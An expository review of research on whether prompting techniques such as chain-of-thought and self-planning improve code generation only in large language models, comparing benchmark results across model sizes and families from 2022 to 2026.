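# Whether prompting gains in code generation require large models, and what this implies for future models

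## What a prompting gain is, and where the idea of a size threshold came from

In code generation, a person describes in ordinary language what a program should do, and a language model writes the code. How often that code works depends partly on how the request is worded. Researchers have proposed many prompting techniques, which are ways of phrasing a request, or adding material to it, that raise a model's score without further training. Some of the best-known techniques were reported to help large models but to do nothing for small ones or make them worse. If that is right, a developer with a small model should avoid such techniques, and tests on small models are of little use in predicting how a technique will affect a much stronger one.

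### Models and their sizes

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). It writes by adding one token at a time. The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, the numerical weights that training adjusts. A model's size is its number of parameters, so a 7B model has seven billion.

A model's size is a poor guide to its ability, even in programming alone. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, an early OpenAI model with extra training on Python code. The version with 12 billion parameters solved 28.8% of the paper's test problems, and a version with 300 million solved 13.2%. A general GPT model with 12 billion parameters, without the extra training, solved none.

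Models of one size also differ in what their developers trained them to do. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI that comes in two sizes, 7B and 32B, with three main forms of each. The base model learned to continue text by training on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Further training turns it into an instruction-tuned model, which follows requests and answers briefly. Different further training turns it into a reasoning model, which writes out a long train of thought before its answer whether or not the user asks for one. Telling a model to reason first may therefore help one of these forms a great deal and add almost nothing to another of the same size.

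### Four ways to ask for the same program

In one of the problems Chen and colleagues wrote, the model must write a function that adds up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. Python counts positions from zero, so for the list 5, 8, 7, 1 the answer is 5 + 7 = 12. The solution fits on one line, but the 12B Codex had only a 17% chance of getting it right in a single attempt. The table shows the task under the four kinds of prompt relevant here, with invented wording.

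| Prompt | What the user supplies | What the model should write |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Write a Python function that adds up the odd numbers in even positions of a list." | `return sum(x for x in lst[::2] if x % 2 == 1)` |
| Few-shot | Two or three other tasks, each followed by its finished code, then the same request | The code |
| Chain-of-thought | The same request plus "Let's think step by step", or solved examples that include the reasoning | "Positions start at 0, so I need positions 0, 2, 4 and so on. Of those numbers I keep the odd ones and add them." Then the code |
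| Planning | First, a request for a numbered plan without code; then the task again with the plan attached | "1. Take every second element, starting with the first. 2. Keep the odd ones. 3. Return their sum." Then, in a second reply, the code |

The survey *Towards Better Chain-of-Thought Prompting Strategies* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2023) calls a chain-of-thought prompt few-shot if it contains worked examples and zero-shot if it contains only an instruction to reason. The planning prompt in *Self-planning Code Generation with Large Language Models* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) includes a few examples of short plans. A more recent planning prompt, in *Talking to Itself While Coding* (2026), has no examples and asks for an algorithm with a justification, numbered steps and a list of edge cases. It has a two-call form, like the one in the table, and a one-call form. The one-call form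 puts the plan in comment lines above the code and is hard to distinguish from a chain-of-thought prompt.

### From passed tests to a gain

The problem about odd numbers comes from HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 hand-written Python problems that Chen and colleagues released with Codex. Each problem comes with automatic tests, 7.7 on average, and a program counts as correct only if it passes all of them. The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems for which a single generated program is correct. Pass@k allows k attempts and counts a problem as solved if any of them is correct.

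To estimate pass@k, an evaluator generates n programs for a problem, where n is at least k, and counts the c correct ones. The estimate for that problem is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k programs out of n. The fraction is the probability that all k picks come from the failures. With ten programs of which three are correct, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@5 is already 0.92. The benchmark score is the average over all problems.

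A prompting gain is the score with a technique minus the score with a direct prompt on the same tasks, in percentage points. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a large model solves 82 of the 164 problems when asked directly and 98 with a planning prompt. Its pass@1 rises from 50.0% to 59.8%, a gain of 9.8 points. A small model solves 20 problems directly and 16 with the same planning prompt, so its pass@1 falls from 12.2% to 9.8%, a gain of −2.4 points. A size threshold is a model size below which the gain is zero or negative and above which it is positive. These two results fit that pattern but are weak evidence for it, because the small model's loss is only four problems and could be chance.

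Many papers instead report relative changes, which can mislead when models differ in strength. In the example, the large model gains 16 problems and the small one loses only four, but the relative changes are nearly the same size, a 19.5% increase and a 20% decrease. The headline result of Jiang and colleagues, an improvement in pass@1 of up to 25.4% over direct generation, is also a relative figure.

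### The finding of 2022

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, a Google paper by Wei, Wang and colleagues (January 2022), made the size condition widely known. Its tasks are mainly five collections of maths word problems, including GSM8K, whose grade-school problems take several steps to solve. The others are commonsense questions and small puzzles with letters and coins, and none involve programming.

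The researchers tested each model with two prompts. One began with example questions and their answers, and the other began with examples that also spelled out the reasoning between question and answer. For four of the five maths collections, the researchers used the same eight reasoning examples, which they wrote by hand. The baseline was therefore a few-shot prompt rather than a direct one, so the measured gain is the effect of adding written reasoning to the examples.

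The models came from five families. Four were GPT-3 models, which the researchers presumed to have 350M, 1.3B, 6.7B and 175B parameters. Google's LaMDA came in five sizes from 422M to 137B parameters, and its PaLM came in sizes of 8B, 62B and 540B. UL2 had 20B parameters. Codex, in a later version than the one above, had no stated size.

Wei and colleagues concluded that chain-of-thought prompts improved scores only in models of about 100B parameters or more, and lowered the scores of most models under 10B. Two of the largest gains were on GSM8K, where PaLM 540B went from 17.9% to 56.9% and GPT-3 175B from 15.6% to 46.9%.

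They based their explanation on reading what the models wrote. Smaller models produced "fluent but illogical chains of thought" that led to wrong answers. One question asks how many six-inch pieces can be cut from a four-foot wire. PaLM 62B multiplied four by six and answered 24. PaLM 540B converted the feet to 48 inches, divided by six and answered eight. The researchers sorted 45 of the 62B model's errors by hand. In 20 the model had misunderstood the question, and in 18 it had left out one step. The 540B model corrected many of the errors in both groups. The smallest models had more basic problems, including weak arithmetic and a failure to copy a pattern of steps onto new symbols. They also often repeated themselves or wandered without giving a final answer that the scorer could read, which accounts for some of the measured harm.

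Control prompts support the view that the gain comes from the content of the reasoning steps. On GSM8K, LaMDA 137B scored 6.5% with bare answers and 14.3% with reasoning before the answer. It scored 6.4% when prompted to write a row of dots instead of the reasoning, which added tokens without content, and 6.1% when the reasoning came after the answer. If the gain comes from correct intermediate steps, a model that cannot produce them will not benefit, and wrong steps can lead it away from a correct answer it would otherwise have guessed. This is a reason to expect that a model needs some minimum competence, but not that the minimum falls at any particular number of parameters. The researchers also noted that their larger models had typically received more training computation.

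### Emergent abilities

In June 2022 an overlapping group of researchers gave the pattern a general name. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if it is "not present in smaller models but is present in larger ...". They concluded that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extending the trend of the smaller models. They also called a prompting technique emergent if it does not improve results, or makes them worse, until the model is large enough. Chain-of-thought prompting was one of their main examples.

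People who cite the paper for a threshold tend to drop its caution. The scale at which an ability first appears, the paper states, depends on several factors and is not a fixed property of the ability, and its aim was not to claim that any specific scale is required. Its own list of examples bears this out. Chain-of-thought prompting appears there at 68B for maths word problems with LaMDA, at 62B for a set of yes-or-no questions with PaLM, and at 175B for the zero-shot version with GPT-3. The paper also lists 14 tasks on which PaLM 62B beat chance while the much larger LaMDA 137B and GPT-3 175B did not, and the researchers suggested better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. They expected later work to bring some abilities to smaller models. (Whether such jumps are real or a by-product of all-or-nothing scoring is a separate dispute.)

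### Three claims that travel together

"Prompting techniques need large models" can mean that small models gain nothing from them, that small models do worse with them, or that the gain keeps growing as models get larger. The full results of the January paper include evidence for each claim and a clear exception to the last. The scores below are percentages of problems solved, and SVAMP and MultiArith are two more sets of maths word problems.

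| Model | Problems | Bare-answer examples | Examples with reasoning | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 6.7B | SVAMP | 6.1 | 3.1 | −3.0 |
| UL2 20B | GSM8K | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| PaLM 8B | GSM8K | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
| PaLM 62B | GSM8K | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM 540B | GSM8K | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |
| PaLM 8B | MultiArith | 4.2 | 15.8 | +11.6 |
| PaLM 62B | MultiArith | 7.3 | 73.7 | +66.4 |
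| PaLM 540B | MultiArith | 42.2 | 94.7 | +52.5 |

GPT-3 6.7B's very low score fell by half, while UL2 20B's barely changed. This difference matters to users because a harmful technique loses correct answers, while a useless one only wastes computing time. PaLM 62B tripled its GSM8K score and PaLM 8B gained on MultiArith, so even in 2022 "about 100B" parameters was a rough summary of many curves.

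The claim that the gain grows steadily with model size holds for PaLM on GSM8K but not on MultiArith, where the 62B model gained more than the 540B model. This is because the larger model already solved 42.2% of the problems without written reasoning and finished close to the maximum. A gain can have a size threshold without growing above it, so projecting the gain onto stronger models requires evidence about growth as well as evidence of a threshold.

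Later accounts blurred these distinctions. The 2023 survey by Yu and colleagues cites the original paper for a turning point of about ten billion parameters, which is a tenth of the paper's figure. It also presents the lack of a positive effect below that size and the illogical text produced by small models as if they were one finding.

### What smaller models do now

The 100B figure does not hold as a general rule. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, tested 29 openly available instruction-tuned models, none above 35B, on mathematics, logic and reading tasks. On GSM8K, the median gain from a chain-of-thought prompt over a request for the answer alone was 50 points, more than PaLM 540B had gained in 2022. They also tested the earlier claims that chain-of-thought prompting harms small models and that its gain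 grows with size. For this they used eight series of models, each from one developer and one generation in several sizes. The prompt harmed the smallest model in none to three of the eight series, depending on the benchmark and on how they obtained the comparison answer. Compared with a request for the answer alone, the gain rose with size in seven series on competition mathematics but in only four on GSM8K.

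The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still states that chain-of-thought prompting needs a model of sufficient size, but adds that this size keeps falling as training methods improve and developers train models on step-by-step reasoning. For example, Ettinger and colleagues included instruction data and written reasoning in the later training of the Olmo 3 base models, so even the 7B base model has been trained on the kind of reasoning that chain-of-thought prompts are meant to elicit. The 100B figure therefore reflects the models of 2022 and how developers trained them more than it reflects the technique itself.

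All of these tests concern mathematics, logic and reading, and their results may not carry over to programming. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024), which covers 14 models on 20 datasets, found large benefits mainly in maths and logic and much smaller ones elsewhere. However, Jiang and colleagues had already applied the size condition to programming in 2023, when they described self-planning as an emergent ability that appears only in large enough models.

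## Planning prompts and the separate abilities to write and follow a plan

Jiang and colleagues based their size condition on self-planning, which requires a model to write a plan and then turn it into code. A model may be able to do one but not the other. If a small model gains nothing from self-planning, its plans may be bad, or it may be unable to turn even a good plan into working code. Only the second problem would rule out planning for small models, because a developer can get around the first by supplying a plan from another source.

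### How self-planning works

The planning step uses a few-shot prompt that lists several programming tasks, each with a human-written plan, and ends with the new task. In one example, the program receives a text such as "5 apples and 6 oranges" and the total number of fruits in a basket, and must return the number of mangoes. The plan has four steps: extract the two numbers, add them, subtract the sum from the total and return the result. The model continues the pattern by writing a plan for the new task, then uses that plan in the coding step.

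The example plans are deliberately sketchy. Each step is a short instruction, such as "check whether a number is prime", with no explanation of how to do it. Jiang and colleagues argue that a detailed description of a program in words is about as hard to get right as the program itself. A short plan splits the task into parts and leaves the details to the coding stage.

One example is a HumanEval task to compute the "special factorial" of a number, the product of the factorials of all whole numbers from one up to it. When prompted directly, code-davinci-002, a later version of Codex, wrote a program for the ordinary factorial. With a plan, it wrote the ordinary factorial as a helper function and used that to compute the special one. Across HumanEval, its programs contained one helper function in total with the direct prompt and 37 with self-planning, which supports the idea that plans make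 the model split up tasks. Its pass@1 rose from 48.1% to 60.3% with self-planning.

### One score, two probabilities

Jiang and colleagues write the process as a product of two probabilities:

P(code | task) = P(code | plan, task) × P(plan | task).

The factor on the right is the probability that the model writes a particular plan for the task. The other is the probability that it then writes a particular program from the task and that plan. (Strictly, the probability of a program is the sum of this product over all possible plans. The researchers simplify by using only one plan, the one the model produces when it always picks the most probable next token.)

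A model that is bad at coding from plans will score badly however good its plans are, because its rates of writing sound plans and of coding from them multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one model writes a sound plan for 60% of tasks but turns only 2% of those plans into working code. Another writes a sound plan for only 2% of tasks but turns 60% of those into working code. If neither ever succeeds with a faulty plan, both score 1.2%. Judging by the score alone, neither model would seem able to plan, although the first plans quite well.

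The same reasoning explains how planning can do harm. Let q be the share of tasks for which the model writes a sound plan, a its success rate with sound plans and b its success rate with faulty ones. Its score with self-planning is then

q × a + (1 − q) × b.

Suppose a model solves 45% of problems when its plan is sound, 10% when its plan is flawed, and 30% with a direct prompt. Planning then helps only if more than 57% of its plans are sound. If 50% are sound, its score falls by 2.5 percentage points, and if 70% are sound, it rises by 4.5, even though the model is equally good at coding from a plan in both cases. If larger models write better plans, this threshold in plan quality will look like a threshold in model size, but anything else that improves the plans would also move a model across it.

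Researchers can separate the ability to write a plan from the ability to follow one by holding one fixed. If several models write code from the same plans, their scores differ because of how well they follow plans and how well they code in general. If one model writes code from several models' plans, its scores differ because of the plans. Researchers can't tell from scores with supplied plans whether the model writing the code could have planned for itself, since a plan may name an algorithm that the model would never have found. A rise in score with supplied plans is therefore not a prompting gain in the ordinary sense, because another model or a person wrote the plan.

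### The test from 350M to 175B parameters

Jiang and colleagues ran both kinds of test on seven OpenAI models. They gave each model a direct prompt, then had it write its own plans, and finally gave it the plans code-davinci-002 had written. The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval, in percent, with the model sizes the researchers list.

| Model | Size | Direct | Own plans | Plans from code-davinci-002 |
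|---|---|---|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 350M | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| text-babbage-001 | 1B | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| text-curie-001 | 6.7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| code-cushman-001 | 13B | 34.0 | 30.1 | 44.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | 175B | 48.1 | 50.0 | 57.1 |
| code-davinci-002 | 175B | 48.1 | 59.0 | (same as own) |
| text-davinci-003 | 175B | 55.1 | 65.4 | 65.4 |

The 13B model is the most informative because self-planning lowered its score by 3.9 points, while supplied plans raised it by 10.9. The researchers scored 156 of the 164 problems, excluding those they used as examples. The model solved 53 of the 156 directly, 47 with its own plans and 70 with the supplied ones. The loss of six problems could be chance, but the gain of 17 is much less likely to be. The model could follow a plan well enough to benefit from it, but it was weak at writing one.

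Jiang and colleagues concluded from these results that self-planning is "an emergent ability" of large enough models, while planning itself helps most models. The claim about planning itself has better support. The three smallest models could barely program, so planning had no room to lower their scores and little chance of raising them. Even when the researchers gave credit for each test passed, all three stayed below 5%. These models' lack of training on code is a likelier cause than their size, because even the 300M Codex had outscored the general 12B GPT model on HumanEval. Excluding these three leaves only one model below 175B as evidence for a size threshold.

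The three models listed at 175B gained 10.9, 1.9 and 10.3 points from self-planning, and the gain of 1.9 amounts to three problems. Listed size cannot explain this spread, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to training on code and further training on human feedback. They also found that text-davinci-003 did equally well with its own plans and with those of code-davinci-002, and inferred that it was better than code-davinci-002 at programming but no better at planning.

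The comparison was also uneven because the direct prompt contained no examples. The planning prompt contained eight example plans in the main experiment and four in the test across model sizes, where the small models had little room for input. In the main experiment, code-davinci-002 scored 52.6% with a few-shot prompt that showed tasks and finished code but no plans. Examples alone therefore added 4.5 points, more than a third of the 12.2-point gain. The gain also depended on the number of example plans, as the model scored 53.2% with one and 60.3% with eight. Jiang and colleagues report no few-shot scores for the other models, so it is unclear how much of the pattern across sizes comes from the examples.

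*Structured Chain-of-Thought Prompting for Code Generation* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) offers a fairer comparison, because its few-shot, chain-of-thought and planning prompts all had three examples built on the same tasks. Its plans list the program's inputs and outputs and use explicit loops and if-conditions. With these plans, pass@1 on HumanEval was up to 13.79% higher, in relative terms, than with ordinary chain-of-thought examples. The prompt for the coding step also includes a warning that the plan may contain errors and an instruction to check it, which could reduce the harm from faulty plans. But Li and colleagues tested only ChatGPT and Codex, so their results provide no evidence about the effect of model size.

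### Models under 10B with their own and with better reasoning

In *Chain-of-Thought in Neural Code Generation*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) studied small models trained on code. They defined a lightweight model as one with fewer than 10B parameters, small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. They asked whether such models can write good reasoning about a program, and whether the models can use good reasoning from another source. Their term "reasoning" refers to a short list of numbered steps, close to what Jiang and colleagues call a plan.

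In the test of plan writing, each model saw a few examples and then wrote steps for the HumanEval tasks. GPT-3.5 judged whether the steps described the same function as the reference code. The table shows six of the ten models that were also tested as coders. All figures are percentages, and the last four columns are scores on HumanEval.

| Model | Steps that match the code | Direct | Own steps | Self-planning | Steps from GPT-3.5 |
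|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 350M | 0.6 | 14.6 | 12.8 | 18.3 | 24.4 |
| CodeGen 6B | 28.7 | 27.4 | 31.1 | 28.7 | 43.3 |
| StarCoder 1B | 31.7 | 12.8 | 12.8 | 17.7 | 28.7 |
| StarCoder 7B | 78.7 | 22.0 | 29.9 | 25.6 | 41.5 |
| CodeT5+ 220M | 0.6 | 12.2 | 14.0 | 12.2 | 23.2 |
| CodeT5+ 6B | 7.3 | 26.2 | 32.3 | 34.1 | 47.6 |

Most of these models wrote poor steps, but size explains only part of the differences. StarCoder improved steadily from 1B to 7B parameters, but CodeGen and CodeT5+ did worse at 6B than at 2B. CodeLlama 7B matched the reference code on 82.3% of tasks, close to the 86.6% of ChatGLM, a general model with 130B parameters.

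All ten coding models scored higher when given steps written by GPT-3.5, with gains of 9.8 to 22.6 points. Even CodeT5+ 220M nearly doubled its score. A model therefore needs far fewer than 100B parameters to follow a plan on easy problems, and even in 2023 it needed fewer than 13B.

The size of these gains is doubtful, though, because Yang and colleagues define their score so that a model receives the steps only for tasks on which its direct attempt has failed. That would give it a second attempt at every failed task, which can succeed by luck. Under this rule no score could fall below the direct one, yet CodeGen 350M fell from 14.6% to 12.8% with its own steps, so the researchers cannot have applied the rule throughout. CodeT5+ 6B's score rose by six points when it used its own steps, even though they matched the reference code on only 7.3% of tasks, so something other than good reasoning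 probably contributed to that rise. The large gains with GPT-3.5's steps are harder to attribute to luck, since models with their own steps had the same opportunity for lucky second attempts and gained far less.

Yang and colleagues then trained CodeLlama 7B on 9,000 examples of steps that GPT-3.5 had written. The steps from the resulting model, COTTON, matched the reference code on 93.3% of the HumanEval tasks, the same figure as for GPT-3.5. With COTTON's steps, StarCoder 7B scored 37.2%, up from 22.0%. With suitable training data, a small model can thus learn to write good plans for simple functions.

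### Planner and coder varied independently

*Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests more recent models on much harder problems. The researchers paired planners, the models that write the plan, with coders, the models that write the program, and tried many models in both roles. Each planner wrote three plans for every task without seeing any examples. All coders worked from the same three plans, and the score is the average over them. The main benchmark was 175 programming-contest problems from LiveCodeBench, published between January and April 2025. The researchers switched off thinking mode in models where it is optional, so the results apply to brief plans and not to the long reasoning of reasoning models.

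The table shows pass@1 on these problems, in percent. The gain is from plans each model wrote itself. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest planner in the study, is an OpenAI model of undisclosed size. The table gives total parameters for the DeepSeek models, only a small part of which are active for each token.

| Coder | Direct | Own plans | Gain (points) | Plans from GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 24.6 | 25.0 | +0.4 | 50.1 |
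| Qwen3 8B | 24.6 | 26.3 | +1.7 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 28.0 | 30.3 | +2.3 | 55.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 27.4 | 31.6 | +4.2 | 53.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.9 | 17.1 | −1.7 | 26.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 25.7 | 25.1 | −0.6 | 44.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 30.3 | 27.6 | −2.7 | 52.0 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 23.4 | 19.4 | −4.0 | 40.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 29.1 | 25.9 | −3.2 | 52.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 32.6 | 29.5 | −3.0 | 56.6 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 46.9 | 48.2 | +1.3 | 68.0 |
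| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (552B) | 65.1 | 56.6 | −8.6 | 73.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (1.6T) | 53.7 | 50.7 | −3.0 | 72.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7 | 66.9 | +1.1 | (same as own) |

These results don't show a general size threshold above which self-planning consistently helps. Qwen3 comes closest, with a gain that grows from 4B to 32B. Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 scored lower with self-planning at every size, and so did both DeepSeek models, by far the largest of known size. One percentage point is fewer than two problems on this benchmark, so small individual differences mean little. But the second benchmark, 217 tasks that each ask for a single Python function, gave a similar result. All six Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 models lost again, by 2 to 6.5 points. Qwen3 4B lost 2.3 points, and the three larger Qwen3 models gained 0.2 to 2.2.

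The planning prompt may partly explain the losses, because it required a final plan and ruled out deliberation, alternatives and self-correction. Under the direct prompt, a model could write up to 8,192 tokens and the researchers scored only the last block of code, so it could reason before writing the program. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Plans from GPT-5.6 Sol raised every other model in the table above its direct-prompt score. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash lost 8.6 points with its own plans but gained 7.8 with GPT-5.6 Sol's. In 2023, code-cushman-001 likewise could use good plans but did not write them. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has about 40 times as many parameters, so this combination is not limited to small models.

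The effect of a coder's size on its gains from planning also varied by model family. The four Qwen3 models gained 25 to 28 points from GPT-5.6 Sol's plans, almost regardless of size, while Gemma 3 gained 7 points at 4B and 22 at 27B. With the same plans, Qwen3 4B solved half of the problems and Gemma 3 4B solved about a quarter. A model clearly needs some minimum coding skill to benefit from a plan, but its parameter count does not show whether it has that skill.

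Wang and colleagues also improved coders without changing their size. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B on a million ordinary programming examples, none chosen to teach it to follow plans. Its score on the function benchmark when following plans written by GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 23.4% to 30.3%.

### What a better plan can replace

Wang and colleagues emphasise that Qwen3 4B reached 37.71% on LiveCodeBench with plans from Qwen3.5 27B, while Qwen3 32B, a model eight times larger, scored 27.43% with a direct prompt. This shows that a small coder can carry out much of a better planner's plan. The 4B model still scored below its planner, which reached 46.9% when it wrote the code directly. The planner is slightly smaller than Qwen3 32B but belongs to a newer generation and is far stronger. With the same plans, Qwen3 32B scored 40.2%, only 2.5 points more than the 4B model.

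A plan seems to help when it is better than what the coder would have worked out by itself. Plans from Gemma 3 27B raised Qwen3 4B's score from 24.6% to 29.7% but lowered Gemma 3 27B's own score. Qwen3.8 27B, the strongest of the mid-sized coders, scored 58.3% without a plan. Its score fell to 50.9% with plans from its weaker predecessor, Qwen3.5 27B, and rose to 71.1% with plans from GPT-5.6 Sol.

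Within a model family, larger planners generally wrote more useful plans. With Qwen3 4B as the coder, the score rose from 23.4% to 29.7% as the Gemma 3 planner grew from 4B to 27B. Larger coders generally did better too, but with a strong planner the benefit was smaller among the strongest coders. With GPT-5.6 Sol's plans, the two 27B Qwen coders scored 68.0% and 71.1%, while the three much stronger models scored between 66.9% and 73.0%. Wang and colleagues conclude that it can make sense to plan with a large model and code with a much smaller one.

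One of their cases shows that a model can write a sound plan without being able to follow it. The problem asks for the sum of the smallest and largest elements over all subsequences (selections of elements from a list) of limited length. Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B both failed it with a direct prompt. Qwen3 then wrote a sound plan to sort the list and count how often each element is the smallest or largest, without listing every subsequence. Qwen3 could not turn this plan into a correct program, but Ministral could. When Ministral wrote the plan, it chose a different method, and neither model produced a working program from it. Across the whole benchmark, Ministral was better at coding and Qwen3 was better at planning.

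### Six coders with plans from stronger models

*Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests six coding models, four of them with known sizes from 7B to 480B. In the condition it calls "self-planning", the models did not write their own plans, as the term suggests. GPT-5-Mini, a smaller relative of GPT-5, wrote the plans for all of them. The study therefore measures how well the models use supplied plans, and its results do not show the size at which a model starts to plan well.

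The table shows average pass@1 over six Python benchmarks, in percent. These averages are calculated from the individual benchmark scores because the paper's printed averages for Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and GPT-3.5 are swapped with those for another prompt. The last column leaves out MHPP, which has 210 fairly difficult, handmade problems.

| Coder | Direct | Plans from GPT-5-Mini | Gain (points) | Gain without MHPP |
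|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 43.6 | 49.8 | +6.2 | +1.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 56.8 | 58.5 | +1.7 | −0.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 56.9 | 60.0 | +3.1 | +1.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 60.0 | 61.6 | +1.6 | −0.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 45.7 | 55.2 | +9.5 | +5.6 |
| GPT-5 | 59.8 | 61.1 | +1.2 | −0.7 |

The coders with the lowest direct scores gained most, the opposite of what a size threshold would produce. Much of the benefit came from MHPP, where every model gained at least 11 points. On the other five benchmarks, the plans made little difference to any model except GPT-3.5. GPT-5's small gain is hard to interpret because its plans came from a weaker model and may have contained little that GPT-5 could not have produced itself.

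Jin and colleagues tested plan quality more directly on versions of HumanEval in 12 programming languages. They compared structured plans of the kind Li and colleagues introduced, from GPT-5-Mini and from a 7B model trained to write them. Averaged over the six models that wrote the code, GPT-5-Mini's plans raised the score by nearly five points, while the 7B model's plans lowered it by nearly three. GPT-5 lost more than four points with the 7B model's plans, so weak plans affected even a very capable coder. GPT-5-Mini's plans were also longer, averaging 380 tokens against 150, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of correct content from that of more detail.

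The researchers then compared pairs of models from one family, one larger and one smaller, using identical structured plans. Across four benchmarks, only one of the two models solved the task in 174 cases, and it was the larger model in 117 of them (67%). They take this as evidence that small models cannot extract all the information in a plan.

The data do not fully support that interpretation, because larger models also solve more tasks without plans. The comparison needs the same count for direct prompts, which the paper does not report. The HumanEval scores allow a rough check. With a direct prompt, GPT-5 solved 45 more of the 164 problems than GPT-3.5, but only seven more when both had the same structured plans. The lead of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B over the 7B version fell from 19 problems to eight. The gaps inevitably narrowed partly because the larger models already solved around 90% or more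 and had little room to improve. But if only large models could use the plans, the gaps would have widened. In the third pair, Qwen3-Coder 480B alone succeeded in 21 cases and the 30B version alone in 20, so 16 times as many parameters brought almost no advantage.

The errors in the 174 cases were mostly ordinary programming mistakes. In 107 cases, the program mishandled a data type, a list index or a boundary case. In another 37, the reasoning was sound but the code did not match it, for example because the program used a function without importing it. The smaller model made 32 of those 37 errors, which is the clearest sign in the study that small models are worse specifically at following plans.

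Hadhoud, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026), in *Idea First, Code Later*, tested 19 models on 83 programming-contest problems with solution outlines written by experts. Some models improved when they wrote their own outline before coding, and the experts' outlines helped considerably more. Even with a correct outline, the models often failed to write a working program. On problems of this difficulty, scores are therefore limited both by how well a model plans and by how well it follows a plan.

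## Step-by-step prompts in small and mid-sized code models

Unlike self-planning, an instruction to "think step by step" has the model reason and write the program in a single reply. In the clearest report of a prompt harming a small code model, this instruction lowered a 1.5B model's HumanEval score by 15 percentage points.

### How a request to reason can lose correct programs

Evaluators limit reply length to save computing time, and a model that reasons first may reach the limit before finishing the program, which then fails its tests even if the reasoning was good. A model that writes the program first and explains it afterwards loses only part of the explanation.

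The scoring software must also be able to find and run the code. Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Evaluating the Environmental Impact of using SLMs and Prompt Engineering*, tested 11 open models from 1B to 34B with DSPy, a framework that requires the model to put its program in a labelled field of the reply. Even with a direct prompt, more than 90% of the answers from StarCoder2 3B could not be parsed. One answer was a row of zeros instead of a function. Asking for reasoning adds prose to the reply, which creates more ways to break the format.

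Wrong reasoning can also mislead the model, as it did in the maths tests of 2022, but the link between reasoning and program is fairly loose. *Are They All Good?* (2025) examined pairs of reasoning and code and found that 18.5% of programs had errors even though the reasoning was correct. Among the correct programs, 11.9% had errors in their reasoning.

### One comment line in base and tuned models

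Ghoshal, Basak and colleagues (2026), in *Think Less, Code Better*, placed the one-line comment "# Think step by step before implementing" before each task. They tested Qwen2.5-Coder at 1.5B, 7B and 14B and DeepSeek-Coder at 1.3B, each in base and instruction-tuned versions. The models used greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token, and could write at most 512 tokens.

The table shows pass@1 on HumanEval, in percent, and the gains in percentage points. The researchers also used 500 problems from MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, and 381 from LiveCodeBench. A dash means they did not run the test.

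| Model | HumanEval, direct | HumanEval, step-by-step | Gain | Gain on MBPP | Gain on LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B base | 9.8 | 23.2 | +13.4 | +4.0 | +3.4 |
| Qwen 7B base | 17.7 | 34.1 | +16.5 | – | – |
| Qwen 14B base | 15.9 | 44.5 | +28.7 | – | – |
| Qwen 1.5B tuned | 64.6 | 49.4 | −15.2 | −3.6 | −2.6 |
| Qwen 7B tuned | 84.1 | 83.5 | −0.6 | – | – |
| Qwen 14B tuned | 84.1 | 86.6 | +2.4 | – | – |
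| DeepSeek 1.3B base | 9.1 | 6.7 | −2.4 | −2.2 | – |
| DeepSeek 1.3B tuned | 67.7 | 65.9 | −1.8 | −1.0 | −1.3 |

With the comment, the tuned 1.5B Qwen model solved 81 of the 164 HumanEval problems, down from 106 without it. The 7B model lost one problem and the 14B model gained four, and either change could be due to chance. The tuned DeepSeek model, which is slightly smaller than the 1.5B Qwen model, lost only three problems, which could also be due to chance. The size threshold that the tuned Qwen models seem to show somewhere above 1.5B may therefore not apply to other models.

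Of the two small tuned models, Qwen gave much longer answers on HumanEval with the comment, averaging 339 tokens instead of 227. DeepSeek's average grew only from 169 to 171, so it seems to have ignored the instruction. Ghoshal and colleagues suggest that Qwen's tuning data contained more explanatory prose and DeepSeek's more bare code, but they could not inspect either data set. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024) offers slight support. Qwen's developers scored candidate training examples partly on their comments and on their educational value for a student, though they also removed most examples that contained no code.

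Ghoshal and colleagues describe instruction tuning as the only difference between the base and tuned versions of a model, but the prompt format also differed. The tuned models received each task as a chat message, and the base models received it as raw text.

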